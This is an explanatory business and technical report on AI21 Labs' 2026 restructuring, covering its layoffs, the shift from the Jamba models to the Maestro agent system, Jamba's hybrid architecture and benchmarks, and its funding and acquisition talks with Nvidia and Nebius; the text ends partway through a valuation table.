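# AI21 Labs in 2026: the restructuring and the Nvidia partnership

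## What AI21 Labs is and the order of events in 2026

AI21 Labs is an artificial-intelligence company based in Tel Aviv. Yoav Shoham, Ori Goshen and Amnon Shashua founded it in 2017 and took the name from "artificial intelligence in the 21st century". For most of its history, AI21 has built language models, the kind of program that runs a chatbot, and sold them to businesses. Investors valued the company at $1.4 billion in 2023, and Google and the chipmaker Nvidia are among its shareholders, according to *Shashua's AI21 Labs laying off 60% of employees* in the Israeli business daily Globes. In May 2026 AI21 cut its staff from about 180 people to about 70 and stopped selling models as standalone products. It kept Maestro, a system for planning, running and checking the work of AI agents.

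Later in the same year, five months after the job cuts, AI21 was in the news again for a new product with Nvidia's support. The order matters because a company that finds a powerful partner after losing most of its staff is in a different position from one that collapses soon after winning the partner.

### The founders

Shoham is a professor emeritus of computer science at Stanford University and a former principal scientist at Google. He has researched game theory and multi-agent systems, the study of how several decision-making programs interact. Goshen is an entrepreneur who previously co-founded Crowdx, a network-analytics company. Shashua is a computer scientist who co-founded Mobileye, a driver-assistance company; OrCam, which makes wearable devices for people with poor sight; and One Zero, a digital bank.

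In mid-2025 AI21 listed Shashua as chairman and Goshen and Shoham as joint chief executives. By late November 2026 the founders' section of AI21's *Our Mission* listed Goshen as sole chief executive and Shoham as chairman, and no longer included Shashua.

### Models, agents and what the customer buys

A language model is a program that predicts the next word of a text. Its developers train it on an enormous amount of writing, adjusting the numbers inside it so that its later predictions are slightly better. These numbers are called parameters, or weights, and a large model has billions of them. After training, the model answers a question by predicting a word or part of a word, adding it to the text, and predicting again from the longer text. It drafts emails and summarises contracts in the same way, starting from a different text.

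Anyone with a model's weights and enough computing power can run it. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and charge customers for each use, or publish them so that anyone can download the model and run it on their own machines, within the terms of the licence. A model released this way is called open-weight. Its developer can't count on a fee for every answer, since customers don't need its servers, so it has to earn much of its money in other ways, such as selling commercial licences or helping customers install and adapt the model. AI21 published the weights of models in its Jamba family, and in 2025 it was also offering "privately deployed models", meaning copies that run inside a customer's own systems.

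An AI agent is a system in which a model carries out a task in several steps, using tools and acting on the results. For example, if a company wants a comparison of five suppliers, a model without tools answers from its training and any text the user supplies. An agent searches the web, copies the figures from the suppliers' price lists, finds that one is missing, searches again and then writes the comparison. The agent can do more, but each step can also go wrong, so a model that answers single questions very well can still be unreliable on long tasks. If each step succeeds 95 per cent of the time, the steps fail independently and nothing catches the failures, a ten-step task succeeds about 60 per cent of the time (0.95^10) and a twenty-step task about 36 per cent.

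Selling a model is different from selling a system. A model is only a component, so the buyer's engineers still have to decide which tools to connect, how to divide the task, what to check and what to do when a check fails. It is also fairly easy to replace. Most language models take in text and return text, so a customer who finds a better or cheaper one can often switch without rebuilding everything else. The seller of a model therefore has to keep up with every other developer on quality and price, more or less permanently.

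The seller of a system takes on those engineering decisions and charges for a working result. The models inside the system need not be the seller's own. If a rival releases a stronger one, the seller can plug it in. AI21's name for its version of this work is agent optimisation: choosing the models, tools, steps and checks of an agent so that it meets set requirements at a given cost and speed. When the company gave up standalone model sales, it said that its models remained the foundation of its expertise but did not bring in enough dependable revenue by themselves, as reported in CTech's *AI21 cuts more than 60% of its workforce in major strategic overhaul*. (CTech is the English-language technology site of Calcalist, another Israeli business daily.)

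As it moves from models to systems, AI21 still competes with large model developers, which build agents too. But it now has to be good at choosing and checking models, and a company of 70 people has a better chance of doing that well than of training the best model.

### From December 2025 to November 2026

Most of the dates below come from the run of headlines on CTech's *AI21 Labs* page, which collects the site's stories about the company.

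- 30 December 2025: CTech reported that Nvidia was in advanced talks to buy AI21 for $2 billion to $3 billion, in a deal aimed mainly at its staff. The top of that range was more than double the 2023 valuation, as SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia could acquire LLM startup AI21 Labs for $3B* (2025) pointed out the same day.
- 8 January 2026: Shashua, then still chairman, confirmed talks with Nvidia and with others, but did not think a deal was close.
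- 9 April 2026: CTech, citing the American technology publication The Information, reported that the talks with Nvidia had failed and that Nebius, a company that rents out computing power for AI, was now discussing a purchase.
- 18 May 2026: AI21 told employees about the cut from roughly 180 people to roughly 70 and the end of standalone model sales. The purchase talks with Nebius ended too, and the two companies signed a commercial agreement instead.
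- 7 July 2026: News came out that Shashua had told AI21 of his intention to leave both the company and its board, in CTech's *Amnon Shashua to leave AI21 after nine years*.
- 21 October 2026: Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, gave the keynote at GTC Berlin, a company conference that ran from 20 to 22 October. Huang urged Europe's AI industry to get moving and promoted a modular system for building data centres quickly, according to The Yeshiva World's *Nvidia CEO Encourages Europe’s Lagging AI Sector* (2026).
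- 5 November 2026: Globes published a long interview in Hebrew with Shoham and Goshen, by Gilead (2026), in *עברנו חמישה שלבי אבל בשעה* (roughly, "We went through five stages of grief, but in an hour"). Its introduction mentions a new AI21 product that had won an "embrace" from Nvidia.

Huang gave his keynote in Berlin five months and three days after the layoffs and about three and a half months after Shashua left. By then AI21 had lost staff, prospective buyers and its chairman, and no further losses of this kind have been reported for that year.

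Nvidia, a shareholder throughout, also had two separate dealings with AI21. The winter talks were about a purchase, and they failed. Whatever Nvidia offered in the autumn, AI21 was by then much smaller and had stopped selling its best-known product.

### No sign of a second restructuring in November

Available reports show no further layoffs or reorganisation at AI21 in November 2026.

The best evidence on whether AI21 made further layoffs after May is CTech's *Full list of Israeli high-tech layoffs in 2026* (2026), a running register whose latest entry is from 18 November. AI21 appears in it once, on 18 May. The register was still active in November, with eleven entries in the first eighteen days. It also includes small layoffs, such as one of roughly nine jobs in early September. Although AI21 has only 70 people, another round on anything like the scale of May would have been well above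 that size.

Two of the November entries look a little like AI21 at first glance. On 4 November CTech listed Explorium, which also dates from 2017 and had also turned to tools for AI agents. Its founders said they could not make a sustainable business of it. The entry for 5 November, the date of the Globes interview, describes an AI developer that was cutting about 20 of its 60 employees and consolidating its model development in Israel. The headcount is close to AI21's, but the executives are not AI21's. According to the entry, the chief technology officer, Misha Feinstein, is taking charge of research and development as the vice-president of research, Ron Mokady, leaves. The story is also missing from CTech's page of AI21 coverage, where the newest item in late November was still the 7 July story about Shashua.

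The lack of a story about another round of cuts on that page doesn't prove there wasn't one, because the page doesn't mention the Berlin keynote either. It is still some evidence, since CTech had followed AI21 closely, with eight stories between the end of December and early July, and would probably have reported more cuts.

Globes' *Layoffs mounting up* (2026), published on 17 November, put the number of people laid off by Israeli technology companies since the start of October at nearly 2,000. It names the software company Nice, the trading platform eToro, the cybersecurity company Axonius, Innoviz and the solar-equipment maker SolarEdge, among others, but not AI21. The article does not claim to be exhaustive, and it leaves one employer with several dozen job losses unnamed. AI21's absence still carries some weight because the reporter, Assaf Gilead, had interviewed the company's two founders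 for Globes less than two weeks earlier, and would have been unlikely to miss a fresh collapse there or leave it out.

AI21's own website offers weak evidence for the same conclusion. In late November its careers section invited applications with the words "We're growing across teams and disciplines", but companies leave such lines up whether business is good or bad.

AI21 made other changes between May and November. Shoham became chairman as a result of Shashua's exit. The company also rewrote its mission, from building trustworthy AI that "powers humanity towards superproductivity" in 2025 to letting every company "own its specialized, frontier-level intelligence" by late November 2026. The new wording changes what AI21 tells customers they are buying, and it may reflect the new product mentioned in the Globes interview. No report connects the new mission with job losses.

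In the interview, the founders were looking back on the spring layoffs, but the way it introduces them is the most likely source of any confusion about their date. Gilead lists four changes of business focus, the dismissal of 60 per cent of the staff and Shashua's departure in one sentence, then turns to the new product and Nvidia. Someone reading that in November, two weeks after the keynote, could easily take the layoffs for recent news. The details match the events of May and July exactly. In May, Globes reported 110 layoffs among 180 employees, which is 61 per cent, and also rounded the figure to 60 per cent in its headline. A second cut of that proportion would have left AI21 with fewer than 30 people, and no one has reported a workforce of that size.

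## Selling its own language models

AI21 built its language models into Wordtune, a writing assistant for individuals. It also sold developers access to its Jurassic models, and from 2024 it offered the open-weight Jamba family. Jamba was cleverly engineered but did not earn enough for AI21 to keep selling models.

### Wordtune and Jurassic

Wordtune came out in October 2020, two years before ChatGPT. It suggests rewordings and expansions of a user's text, and a companion tool, Wordtune Read, summarises documents. Basic use was free, and individuals paid for fuller use. According to *AI21 Labs* (Chen, 2025), a profile for the investment firm Contrary, the app had 10 million users by August 2025 and had made more than 782 million suggestions. That is about 78 suggestions per user over almost five years, so most users can't have used it heavily.

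Shoham has maintained that AI21 never meant Wordtune to be its main business, and the company turned towards business customers in 2021. It kept developing the app until April 2025, according to Calcalist's *Nvidia in advanced talks to acquire AI21 in $2-3 billion deal*, and Chen found it still on the market in August. The most likely reason AI21 stopped development is that general chatbots had caught up, and anyone who already uses one can ask it to reword a paragraph.

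AI21 ran the Jurassic models on its own servers for companies that wanted to build language features into their software. Jurassic-1, from 2021, was among the largest language models of its day, and Chen rates it above DaVinci, the strongest version of OpenAI's GPT-3. Jurassic-2 followed in 2023, and businesses used it through AI21 Studio, a developer platform described in the World Economic Forum's *AI21 Labs*. By 2025 Chen was calling the Jurassic family outdated, and Jamba had replaced it.

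### How Jamba works

Almost every large language model in early 2024 was a transformer, a design that needs more memory as a text gets longer. In March of that year, *Jamba* (Lieber, Lenz and colleagues, 2024) presented a model that replaces most of the layers responsible for this growth with layers that need less memory.

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers (32 in Jamba), each of which adjusts the numbers. Each layer contains a module that brings in information from earlier tokens, followed by a small network that processes each token separately.

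In a transformer, the module is attention. For every token it computes three further lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares the newest token's query with the keys of all the tokens before it, weights each earlier token by how well its key matches the query, and adds up the values in those proportions. In "The contract ends in March, but the tenant can renew it", attention can connect "it" directly to "contract", and could do so even if the words were a hundred pages apart.

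The model reuses the same keys and values for the next token, so it stores them in the key-value cache. The cache grows with every token, and so does the work, because the model compares each new query with a longer list of keys.

Mamba, a design from December 2023, works differently. It is a state-space model: its layers don't keep separate entries for earlier tokens, only a running summary called the state, whose size never changes. At each token, the layer updates the state with a rule of this form:

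h_t = A_t h_{t−1} + B_t x_t

Here x_t is the numbers representing the current token, h_{t−1} is the state before that token, and h_t is the state after it. A_t sets how much of the old state is kept, and B_t sets how much of the new token is added. Both depend on the current token, so a trained layer can keep the date in a contract and let filler words fade. Processing each token takes the same amount of memory and computation whether the text has a hundred tokens or a hundred thousand, but a fixed-size state can't hold everything.

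To choose the ratio of attention to Mamba layers, Lieber and colleagues trained four models with 1.3 billion parameters on 250 billion tokens each. One used only attention, one used only Mamba, and two were hybrids, with one attention layer for every three Mamba layers in the first and for every seven in the second. Both hybrids scored 37.2 on a composite of standard tests, against 36.4 for attention alone and 36.1 for Mamba alone. They chose the 1:7 ratio because it did as well as 1:3 and took less compute to run. The finished Jamba repeats a block of eight layers four times, so 4 of its 32 layers use attention.

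Those composite scores are close together, but three individual tests set the designs much further apart.

| Test | Attention only | Mamba only | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (is a film review positive or negative?) | 84.1 | 48.8 | 90.9 |
| QuAC (questions within a conversation) | 27.9 | 20.2 | 26.6 |
| NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | 45.8 | 27.7 | 43.7 |

On the film reviews, the Mamba-only model often gave answers such as "Very Good" or "3/10" when the examples in its input used "Positive" or "Negative". Lieber and colleagues suspect that without attention a model has trouble picking up a pattern from examples and copying it. Making one layer in eight an attention layer was enough to restore this skill, and in that hybrid they found 12 attention heads, the parallel units inside an attention layer, that seemed to do the copying.

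Jamba also saves computation in the small network that follows each module. Every second layer has 16 of these networks, called experts. A small trained component called a router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the best two. This arrangement, called mixture-of-experts, gives Jamba 52 billion parameters, of which only 12 billion are active for any one token. All 52 billion still have to stay in memory, because the next token may need different experts.

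### What the smaller cache is worth

Take an ordinary transformer with 32 layers. Suppose that each layer has eight key-value heads, that each head stores a key and a value of 128 numbers, and that each number takes up two bytes. For a single token, the cache then holds

32 layers × 8 heads × 128 numbers × 2 (key and value) × 2 bytes = 131,072 bytes, or 128 KB.

A text of 256K (262,144) tokens fills roughly 380 A4 pages. At 128 KB per token, its cache takes 32 GB of memory. If only 4 of the 32 layers use attention, the cache takes 16 KB per token, or 4 GB for the whole text. The Mamba layers also need memory for their states, but that amount doesn't grow with the text's length.

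Lieber and colleagues report the same figures of 4 GB for Jamba and 32 GB for Mixtral, a model of similar size from the French company Mistral. They report 128 GB for the smallest version of Meta's Llama-2, which matches the calculation with 32 key-value heads instead of eight.

This can determine how many chips a customer needs to buy. A high-end AI chip of the time had 80 GB of memory. At one byte per parameter, Jamba's weights take up 52 GB, leaving 28 GB, which is enough for a 4 GB cache but not a 32 GB one. The chip also needs room for intermediate results. Lieber and colleagues reported that Jamba could process texts of 140,000 tokens on one chip. The longest text it could fit was about twice as long as Mixtral's.

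The memory saving grows with the number of users, because they can share one copy of the weights but each text needs its own cache. Ten analysts with ten documents of 256K tokens would need 320 GB of cache (four chips) with the ordinary design and 40 GB (half a chip) with Jamba's.

Jamba was also fast on long texts. With 128K tokens of input on four chips, it produced text three times as fast as Mixtral, while on short inputs the two ran at about the same speed. Speed was therefore a much stronger reason to choose Jamba for checking long contracts than for a chatbot that answers two-line questions.

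AI21 then built a much larger version. *Jamba-1.5* (2024) describes a model with 398 billion parameters, 94 billion of them active for each token. The model can process 256K tokens on a single machine with eight 80 GB chips, partly because AI21 developed a more compact way to store its weights.

### Test results

The early results already showed the pattern of the later ones. In March 2024 the first Jamba roughly matched Mixtral on most standard tests and fell a little behind on some, scoring 67.4 against 70.6 on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge. In August 2024 Jamba 1.5 was tested on RULER, a set of 13 tasks that measure how much of a long input a model can really use. It could use all of its advertised length, while many competitors could use half of theirs or less. *Long Context Gets Up to Speed* reports, though, that the large version scored below Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral Large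 2 on almost all of 11 general tests, even though both of those models have less than a third of its total parameters.

In March 2025 AI21 said that its new Jamba 1.6 beat open models from Mistral, Meta and Cohere (*AI21 Introduces Jamba 1.6*, 2025). Jamba 1.7 followed in July. But in August 2025 Jamba models ranked only 107th and 141st on LM Arena, a site where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one.

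The testing company Artificial Analysis combines ten tests into an Intelligence Index. In June 2026, its *AI21 Labs* page gave Jamba 1.7 Large a score of 11 on version 4.0 of the index. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had the highest score, 51, when the company introduced that version.

By October 2026 Jamba's score had fallen to an estimated 6, according to Artificial Analysis' *Jamba 1.7 Large Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*. The drop almost certainly comes from harder tests, since the weights of a published model don't change. It is fairer to compare Jamba 1.7 with open-weight models of similar size that also answer without first writing out a chain of reasoning. Their median score was 12, twice Jamba's.

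The individual results in LLMBase's *Jamba 1.7 Large*, which come from Artificial Analysis, are more informative. The model scored 39.0 per cent on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, 35.2 per cent on a test of following instructions, and 2.3 per cent on hard command-line tasks of the kind an AI agent has to do. Its 17.3 per cent on reasoning over long documents is the most awkward figure for AI21, because long documents were Jamba's main selling point. A cheap cache makes it affordable to feed a model 300 pages, but doesn't make the model good at drawing conclusions from them.

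AI21 announced Jamba2, its newest generation of models, on 8 January 2026, according to Plushcap's *January 2026 Summaries* (2026). It comes in two sizes: a 3-billion-parameter model for personal devices, and Jamba2 Mini, which has 52 billion parameters, as many as the original Jamba. In a blind comparison on 100 business tasks, evaluators preferred Jamba2 Mini to Ministral3 14B, a small model from Mistral, for quality and factual accuracy. The difference was statistically significant, but the test was AI21's own, and the choice of opponent favoured Jamba2 Mini. Jamba2 Mini does about as much computation per token as a 14-billion-parameter model, but its weights take up nearly four times as much memory.

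AI21 did not release a large version of Jamba2. In May 2026, AI21's documentation page *Jamba* still listed version 1.7, then ten months old, as the company's most powerful model.

### Why the design did not make a lasting business

Calcalist reported estimates that AI21's annual revenue was around $50 million in late 2025. The company had about 200 employees, so it had about $250,000 in revenue per employee to cover salaries, computing and the training of its next model.

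The cost of training a single model was probably not the main problem. A source told CNBC that the Chinese company Moonshot AI spent $4.6 million training Kimi K2 Thinking, a very strong open-weight model released in November 2025. CNBC could not verify the figure, which Simon Willison quotes (Willison (2026), in *9 posts tagged “artificial-analysis”*). Such figures usually leave out salaries and failed experiments, but even at several times that price, AI21 could have paid for one such model out of a year's revenue.

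A language model doesn't last long. AI21 retired Jamba 1.5 about nine months after releasing it and Jamba 1.6 after five, so it had only a few months to earn back the cost of training each version. OpenAI and Anthropic, with revenues in the billions, can spread that cost over far more customers.

AI21 saved money on Jamba2 by reusing the pre-training of Jamba 1.5. Pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous body of text, is usually the most expensive stage. AI21 then added 500 billion tokens of selected text and several later stages of training. This was sensible for a company of its size, but it meant that its newest product in January 2026 relied on work from 2024. AI21's documentation still gave August 2024 as the Jamba family's knowledge cutoff.

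Jamba's unusual architecture also created extra engineering work for AI21. Lieber and colleagues pointed out that engineers had spent six years making transformers run faster, and Jamba could not use all of that work. In January 2026 AI21 described a bug that occasionally made one of its small Jamba models produce confident gibberish during training. According to Plushcap's summary, when memory ran short, vLLM, a popular program for running language models, could misclassify new requests and corrupt the model's stored state. AI21's own staff had to track down the fault, whereas a company that sells an ordinary transformer can leave more of this work to others.

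AI21 also could not keep the idea to itself, because it had published the first Jamba's design and weights and other laboratories were working along similar lines. Papers about mixing attention with layers that need less computation, such as *Taylor-Calibrate* (2026), now cite Jamba alongside Kimi Linear, from Moonshot, and MiniMax-01, from another Chinese developer. Jamba was an early large-scale example of this design, but being early gave AI21 little lasting protection from competitors.

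Pricing did the most visible damage to AI21's language model business. Jamba 1.7 Large cost $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens, or an average of $3.50 per million for a customer using three input tokens for every output token. At the end of July 2026, the Chinese company DeepSeek was charging $0.14 and $0.27 for V4 Flash, an open-weight model that Willison thought might be the best value available. The same mix of tokens cost about 17 cents per million on V4 Flash, roughly a twentieth of AI21's price. The large model's price did not reflect whatever AI21 saved on memory. Jamba Mini 1.6 was much closer to DeepSeek's price, at 25 cents.

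An executive at Latitude, which makes AI-generated games, told an interviewer that the company used AI21 for most of its premium models and liked the service and the freedom to adapt the models. But Chen reports that the executive also found OpenAI "significantly cheaper", thought AI21's models were behind OpenAI's in quality and doubted that AI21 had any lasting advantage.

Releasing open weights made it even harder for AI21 to charge for its models. The licence for Jamba 1.5 and 1.7 restricted some commercial use, so AI21 still had something to sell to large companies. Jamba2 came out under Apache 2.0, which lets any business use the weights without paying. The European Open Source AI Index's *Jamba* (2026) entry found no published training data or training code, but customers who only want to run the model don't need either.

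Few people seem to have taken up the offer anyway. In April 2026, AI21's page on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, showed about 1,560 recent downloads for Jamba2 Mini and 13,700 for Jamba Mini 1.5, which was then well over a year old. These counts miss customers who got the model through a cloud service or made internal copies, so they are only a rough guide to use, but they suggest that the new generation had not caught on among developers.

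### The case for specialised models

When asked about AI21's poor rankings in March 2025, Shoham replied that the company's customers were enterprises and "don't pay much attention to these rankings". This was a reasonable answer. A bank, for example, needs a model that answers questions about its own accounts with almost no errors, not one that can write poetry or solve olympiad problems, and it may be unable to send customers' data to an outside company. A modest model that runs on the bank's own systems can then be a better purchase than the top-ranked model.

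There is some evidence for this view. Chen reports that the French retailer Fnac used Jamba 1.6 to classify its inventory and saw output quality rise by 26 per cent and waiting time fall by 40 per cent. At a digital bank, the small Jamba Mini 1.6 matched OpenAI's GPT-4o on precision. A Samsung director comparing several suppliers found AI21's models easy to adapt. These are only a few favourable cases, and GPT-4o was already almost a year old when Jamba 1.6 came out. One of Shoham's own examples, the digital bank One Zero, is also weaker evidence of demand than it seems, because Shashua co-founded that bank too.

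However, none of these advantages was unique to AI21. A bank can run any open-weight model in-house, and its engineers can train it further on their own examples. Large companies that wanted this were already turning to Llama and Mistral, according to a 2025 survey by the investment firm a16z that Chen cites. There was demand for private, adaptable models, but AI21's were more expensive or weaker than those customers could download for free.

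Free models improved quickly in 2026. In August, Qwen 3.8 27B, a Chinese open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, scored 52 on the Intelligence Index, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and one point behind open-weight models with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters. For a business that wants to keep its data in-house, a model's size matters as much as its score. At one byte per parameter, Qwen's weights take 27 GB and fit on one 80 GB chip, while those of Jamba 1.7 Large take 398 GB. Jamba's smaller cache can make up that difference only when many people are working on very long texts at once.

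Even far richer companies have narrowed their ambitions. In July 2026 Amazon began winding down most of its Nova models, including Premier, Omni, Reel and Canvas, to concentrate on one new frontier model (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models*). Unlike Amazon, AI21 could not afford to bet on a single very large model, and it had stopped selling standalone models two months earlier.

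Shoham had come close to the same conclusion in July 2025, when he argued in MIT Technology Review that businesses should stop treating language models as standalone products and build complete systems around them. AI21 was already selling such a system, Maestro, alongside Jamba. Globes reported that after the May 2026 cuts, the remaining staff would keep improving the algorithms of AI21's language models as well as developing Maestro.

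## The unfinished funding round and the talks with Nvidia

AI21 last completed a funding round at the end of August 2023, while its revenue was still growing fast. It raised $155 million at a valuation of $1.4 billion, more than double its previous valuation of $664 million. Google and Nvidia both took part, Nvidia for the first time. Globes' *Amnon Shashua* quotes a statement in which Jensen Huang praised AI21's "innovative work".

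CTech reported that AI21 added another $53 million in November at the same valuation, partly from Intel Capital and Comcast Ventures. That brought the round to $208 million and the total raised since 2017 to $336 million, according to Intel Capital's *AI21 Completes $208 Million Oversubscribed Series C Round* (2023). Because this was a Series C, the next main round would be a Series D.

The Information had put AI21's revenue at $20 million for 2022 and forecast $50 million for 2023, so investors were paying 28 times the forecast revenue. Shashua told Globes that this was a fair price and not one of the "crazy" valuations of 2021. That was reasonable if revenue kept growing at close to that pace, but at the start of 2026 it was about where it had been in 2023, according to Calcalist's *AI21 never closed its reported $300 million round*. The workforce had shrunk from 260 to about 200, and the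 company had not carried out its plan to hire another 100 people in 2024.

### The $300 million that never arrived

In May 2025 Business Insider reported that AI21 was raising a $300 million Series D from investors including Google and Nvidia. Calcalist's *AI21 Labs raising $300 million Series D to build reliable AI* repeated the news on 10 May and described the round as still in progress. A day later, SiliconANGLE's *AI21 Labs raises $300M from Google and Nvidia* (2025) said AI21 had reportedly raised the money and inferred that its valuation had probably gone up. Globes' *AI21 Labs raising $300m* (2025) described the round as unfinished but called it a Series E.

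AI21 never announced the round, but by the end of the year most people believed it had closed. Calcalist's 30 December story about Nvidia cited reports that AI21 had completed it, while noting that the company had never confirmed this. Two days later, Calcalist reported that the round had never closed.

A funding round normally closes when the investors sign the final contracts and hand over the money. Until then it can fall apart, even if everyone has agreed on the amount. AI21 seems to have reached that agreement, since Globes' *AI21 Labs denies Nvidia acquisition talks* reports that the company had agreed on the $300 million with Nvidia and Google.

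AI21 said the investment talks had turned into talks about a purchase, which caused delays, according to Calcalist's *After AI21 layoffs, Nebius emerges as home for remaining engineers*. The company also blamed the war in Israel for some of its difficulties and said it had enough cash. Its account of the delays is plausible, because an investor that may soon buy a whole company has little reason to pay for a small piece of it first. But it doesn't explain why Google and Nvidia didn't return to the smaller investment when no purchase followed. Two years of flat revenue were probably a bigger factor.

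Even with the extra $300 million, AI21 would have raised far less than the largest developers. In December 2025, Globes' *After raising $700m, AI21 Labs looks for exit* put OpenAI's total at $63 billion and Anthropic's at $46 billion. AI21's total would have been about a hundredth of OpenAI's.

### How much AI21 really raised

Published totals for AI21 range from $336 million to $700 million, and the unfinished round explains nearly all of the difference. The sums are:

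$128 million (before the Series C) + $155 million + $53 million = $336 million

$336 million + $300 million (the unfinished Series D) = $636 million

AI21 has raised about $336 million in total. In May 2025, Calcalist and Globes both reported that the total would reach $636 million if the round went through. In January 2026, after the news that it hadn't, Globes wrote that AI21 had raised no more than $336 million. CTech also gave a total of about $336 million in its July report on Shashua's departure.

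The $700 million in the Globes headline of 30 December 2025 is wrong. No combination of known rounds adds up to it. It is most likely the $636 million rounded up, since the article also says that AI21 held a funding round in May 2025. Globes warned that the amount could be smaller, because AI21 might not draw down everything its investors had promised, and it dropped the figure within two weeks. In April 2026, Calcalist's *Both the utopia and apocalypse scenarios ignore AI's limitations*, an interview with Shoham, still said AI21 had raised about $600 million, three months after Calcalist's own correction. When the interviewer cited that figure in asking whether AI21 was profitable yet, Shoham declined to comment.

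The correct total matters for the sale talks. A hypothetical $500 million offer would have repaid all of AI21's investors if they had put in $336 million, with something left over for the founders and staff, but not if they had put in $636 million. Globes wrote in January that because AI21 had raised so little, it could expect offers that at least returned its investors' money.

### Who said what about the Nvidia talks

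Calcalist's report of 30 December 2025 named no source for the talks or for Nvidia's interest in AI21's staff, and cited "estimates" for the price of $2–3 billion. It also said that the talks had reached the most senior levels in the preceding weeks and that Google had earlier looked into buying AI21.

The Decoder's *Nvidia reportedly in talks to acquire AI start-up AI21 Labs* and SiliconANGLE soon repeated the news, but both relied on Calcalist, so they add no independent support. Globes, which did its own reporting, wrote that AI21 was negotiating with several parties, including Nvidia, and that the company wanted more than $2 billion while the other side was confident of paying much less. At least two unnamed sources told Globes that AI21 was close to having to reconsider its future.

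In an email to staff that day, which Globes obtained, Goshen wrote that both AI21 and Nvidia had denied the story, but also that AI21 was "in talks with a number of potential entities, including Nvidia". His claim about the denials is hard to reconcile with the press coverage. Calcalist wrote that AI21 had declined to comment and that Nvidia had not replied. The Denver Gazette's *Nvidia in advanced talks to buy Israel’s AI21 Labs, report says* (2025) reported that Nvidia had declined to comment. The two companies may have denied the story privately, but none of these outlets quoted a denial from Nvidia.

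Shashua confirmed the talks in an interview with Bloomberg on 7 January 2026, part of AI21's publicity around the CES electronics show. "There are talks with Nvidia and others", he said. This is the strongest evidence that the two companies were talking, because AI21's chairman said it on the record.

AI21 then issued the formal denial it had avoided two weeks earlier. Globes reported on 12 January that the company said it values Nvidia as a partner and investor but "has not held discussions with Nvidia about an acquisition". Globes thought AI21 would have kept quiet if Shashua had not spoken.

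The denial and Shashua's confirmation can both be true if "acquisition" means only the purchase of the company. Globes quotes Shashua speaking of talks and a deal, but not of an acquisition. That word comes from CTech's headline, "Shashua confirms AI21 acquisition discussions". If Nvidia was proposing to hire AI21's staff and license its technology without buying the company, AI21 could truthfully deny acquisition talks. Globes suspected a deal of this kind and noted that large technology companies had been choosing such deals over purchases for the past year. The talks could also have been about an investment.

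AI21's explanation for the failed funding round, that investment talks with Google and Nvidia turned into acquisition talks, is harder to reconcile with the denial. The denial could still be true if the acquisition talks were with Google or another company, which is possible given Google's earlier interest. But most people who read the denial would have concluded that AI21 was not discussing any kind of sale to Nvidia, and that was probably false.

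The April reports make it look even more doubtful. According to Malik (2026), in *NBIS Stock Tests Rally After Report Flags Acquisition Talks*, The Information's story about Nebius also reported that AI21 had discussed a sale to Nvidia in 2025 without success. Calcalist's *Nebius in talks to acquire AI21 after Nvidia deal falls through* said only that the Nvidia talks had reached senior levels and produced no deal. Globes' *Nebius in talks to acquire AI21 Labs* went further, reporting that Nvidia had pulled out. None of the three names a source for how the talks ended or explains why they did.

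When asked in the April interview whether the sale to Nvidia had failed, Shoham didn't answer directly, saying that a sale was "not what we are working toward". He also told Calcalist that AI21's consistent policy was not to comment on rumours of a sale, although the company had flatly denied such a rumour in January.

Two of AI21's founders confirmed that the company was talking to Nvidia, one in public and the other in an email to staff. Everything else about the talks comes from unnamed sources, including how advanced they were, what Nvidia wanted, what it might pay and who ended them. The talks were probably about some form of sale, since Calcalist, Globes and The Information all reported this. There is much less evidence for the reported price.

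### How an acquihire works

In an ordinary purchase, the buyer pays the shareholders for their shares and takes over the whole company, including its staff, patents, customer contracts, debts and lawsuits. Competition authorities often have to approve large deals first, which can take many months, and they may refuse.

An acquihire is a deal made mainly to obtain a company's staff. The buyer may purchase the whole company and then drop its products. In the licence-and-hire version, the buyer does not buy the company's shares. It pays for a licence to use the company's technology and offers jobs to the founders and as many employees as it wants. The company can pass the licence fee on to its shareholders, giving them much of what they would have received from a sale. The company still exists and owns its intellectual property, though it may have few people left to run it.

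Buyers like this arrangement because it is quick. Globes reported that some companies interested in AI21 wanted such a deal to avoid a long regulatory approval process. Authorities can still investigate afterwards, but by then the new staff are usually already working for the buyer. The arrangement also leaves debts and unwanted contracts with the old company.

Nvidia had just made a similar deal with Groq, a start-up that designs chips for running AI models. In late December 2025, according to Calcalist, Nvidia reportedly paid $20 billion for Groq's founder and staff and for access to their technology. Some of Groq's engineers had led Google's work on its own AI chips, the TPUs, which compete with Nvidia's. According to Globes, AI21's suitors had in mind a deal modeled on this one and on Google's with the chatbot company Character.AI.

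Nvidia had much less reason to pay a very high price for AI21 than for Groq. Groq's engineers knew how to build an alternative to Nvidia's main product, so hiring them both strengthened Nvidia and weakened a competitor. AI21's language models run on Nvidia's chips and did not compete with them. The top of the reported price range for AI21 was about a seventh of what Nvidia reportedly paid for Groq.

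In a licence-and-hire deal, employees can refuse to join the buyer or can leave soon afterwards, so buyers tend to make part of the money conditional on their staying for some years. The founders matter most, but Shashua, one of AI21's founders, was unlikely to take a job at Nvidia because he was chief executive of Mobileye and had co-founded another AI company, AAI, in 2023.

### What $2 billion to $3 billion could have been for

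AI21 had about 200 employees at the time, so the reported price comes to:

$2 billion ÷ 200 = $10 million per employee

$3 billion ÷ 200 = $15 million per employee

Calcalist gave the same figures. They express the price per employee, but AI21's staff would not each have received $15 million simply for working there, since most of the money in a sale goes to shareholders. The figures also count employees Nvidia may not have wanted, such as those in sales or administration. AI21 kept only about 70 people in May 2026, most of them developers. If Nvidia wanted a group of that size, the price works out at $29 million to $43 million per person.

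AI21's revenue is too low to justify a price like that. The table compares that price with AI21's 2023 round and with Mistral and the Canadian company Cohere, two developers that also sell models to businesses. The figures for Mistral and Cohere, which Calcalist gave in May 2026, are annualised. They scale up recent sales to a full year, which makes a growing company's revenue look higher than it was over the past year.

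| | Price or valuation | Annual revenue | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21, 2023 round | $1.4 billion | $50 million (forecast) | 28 |
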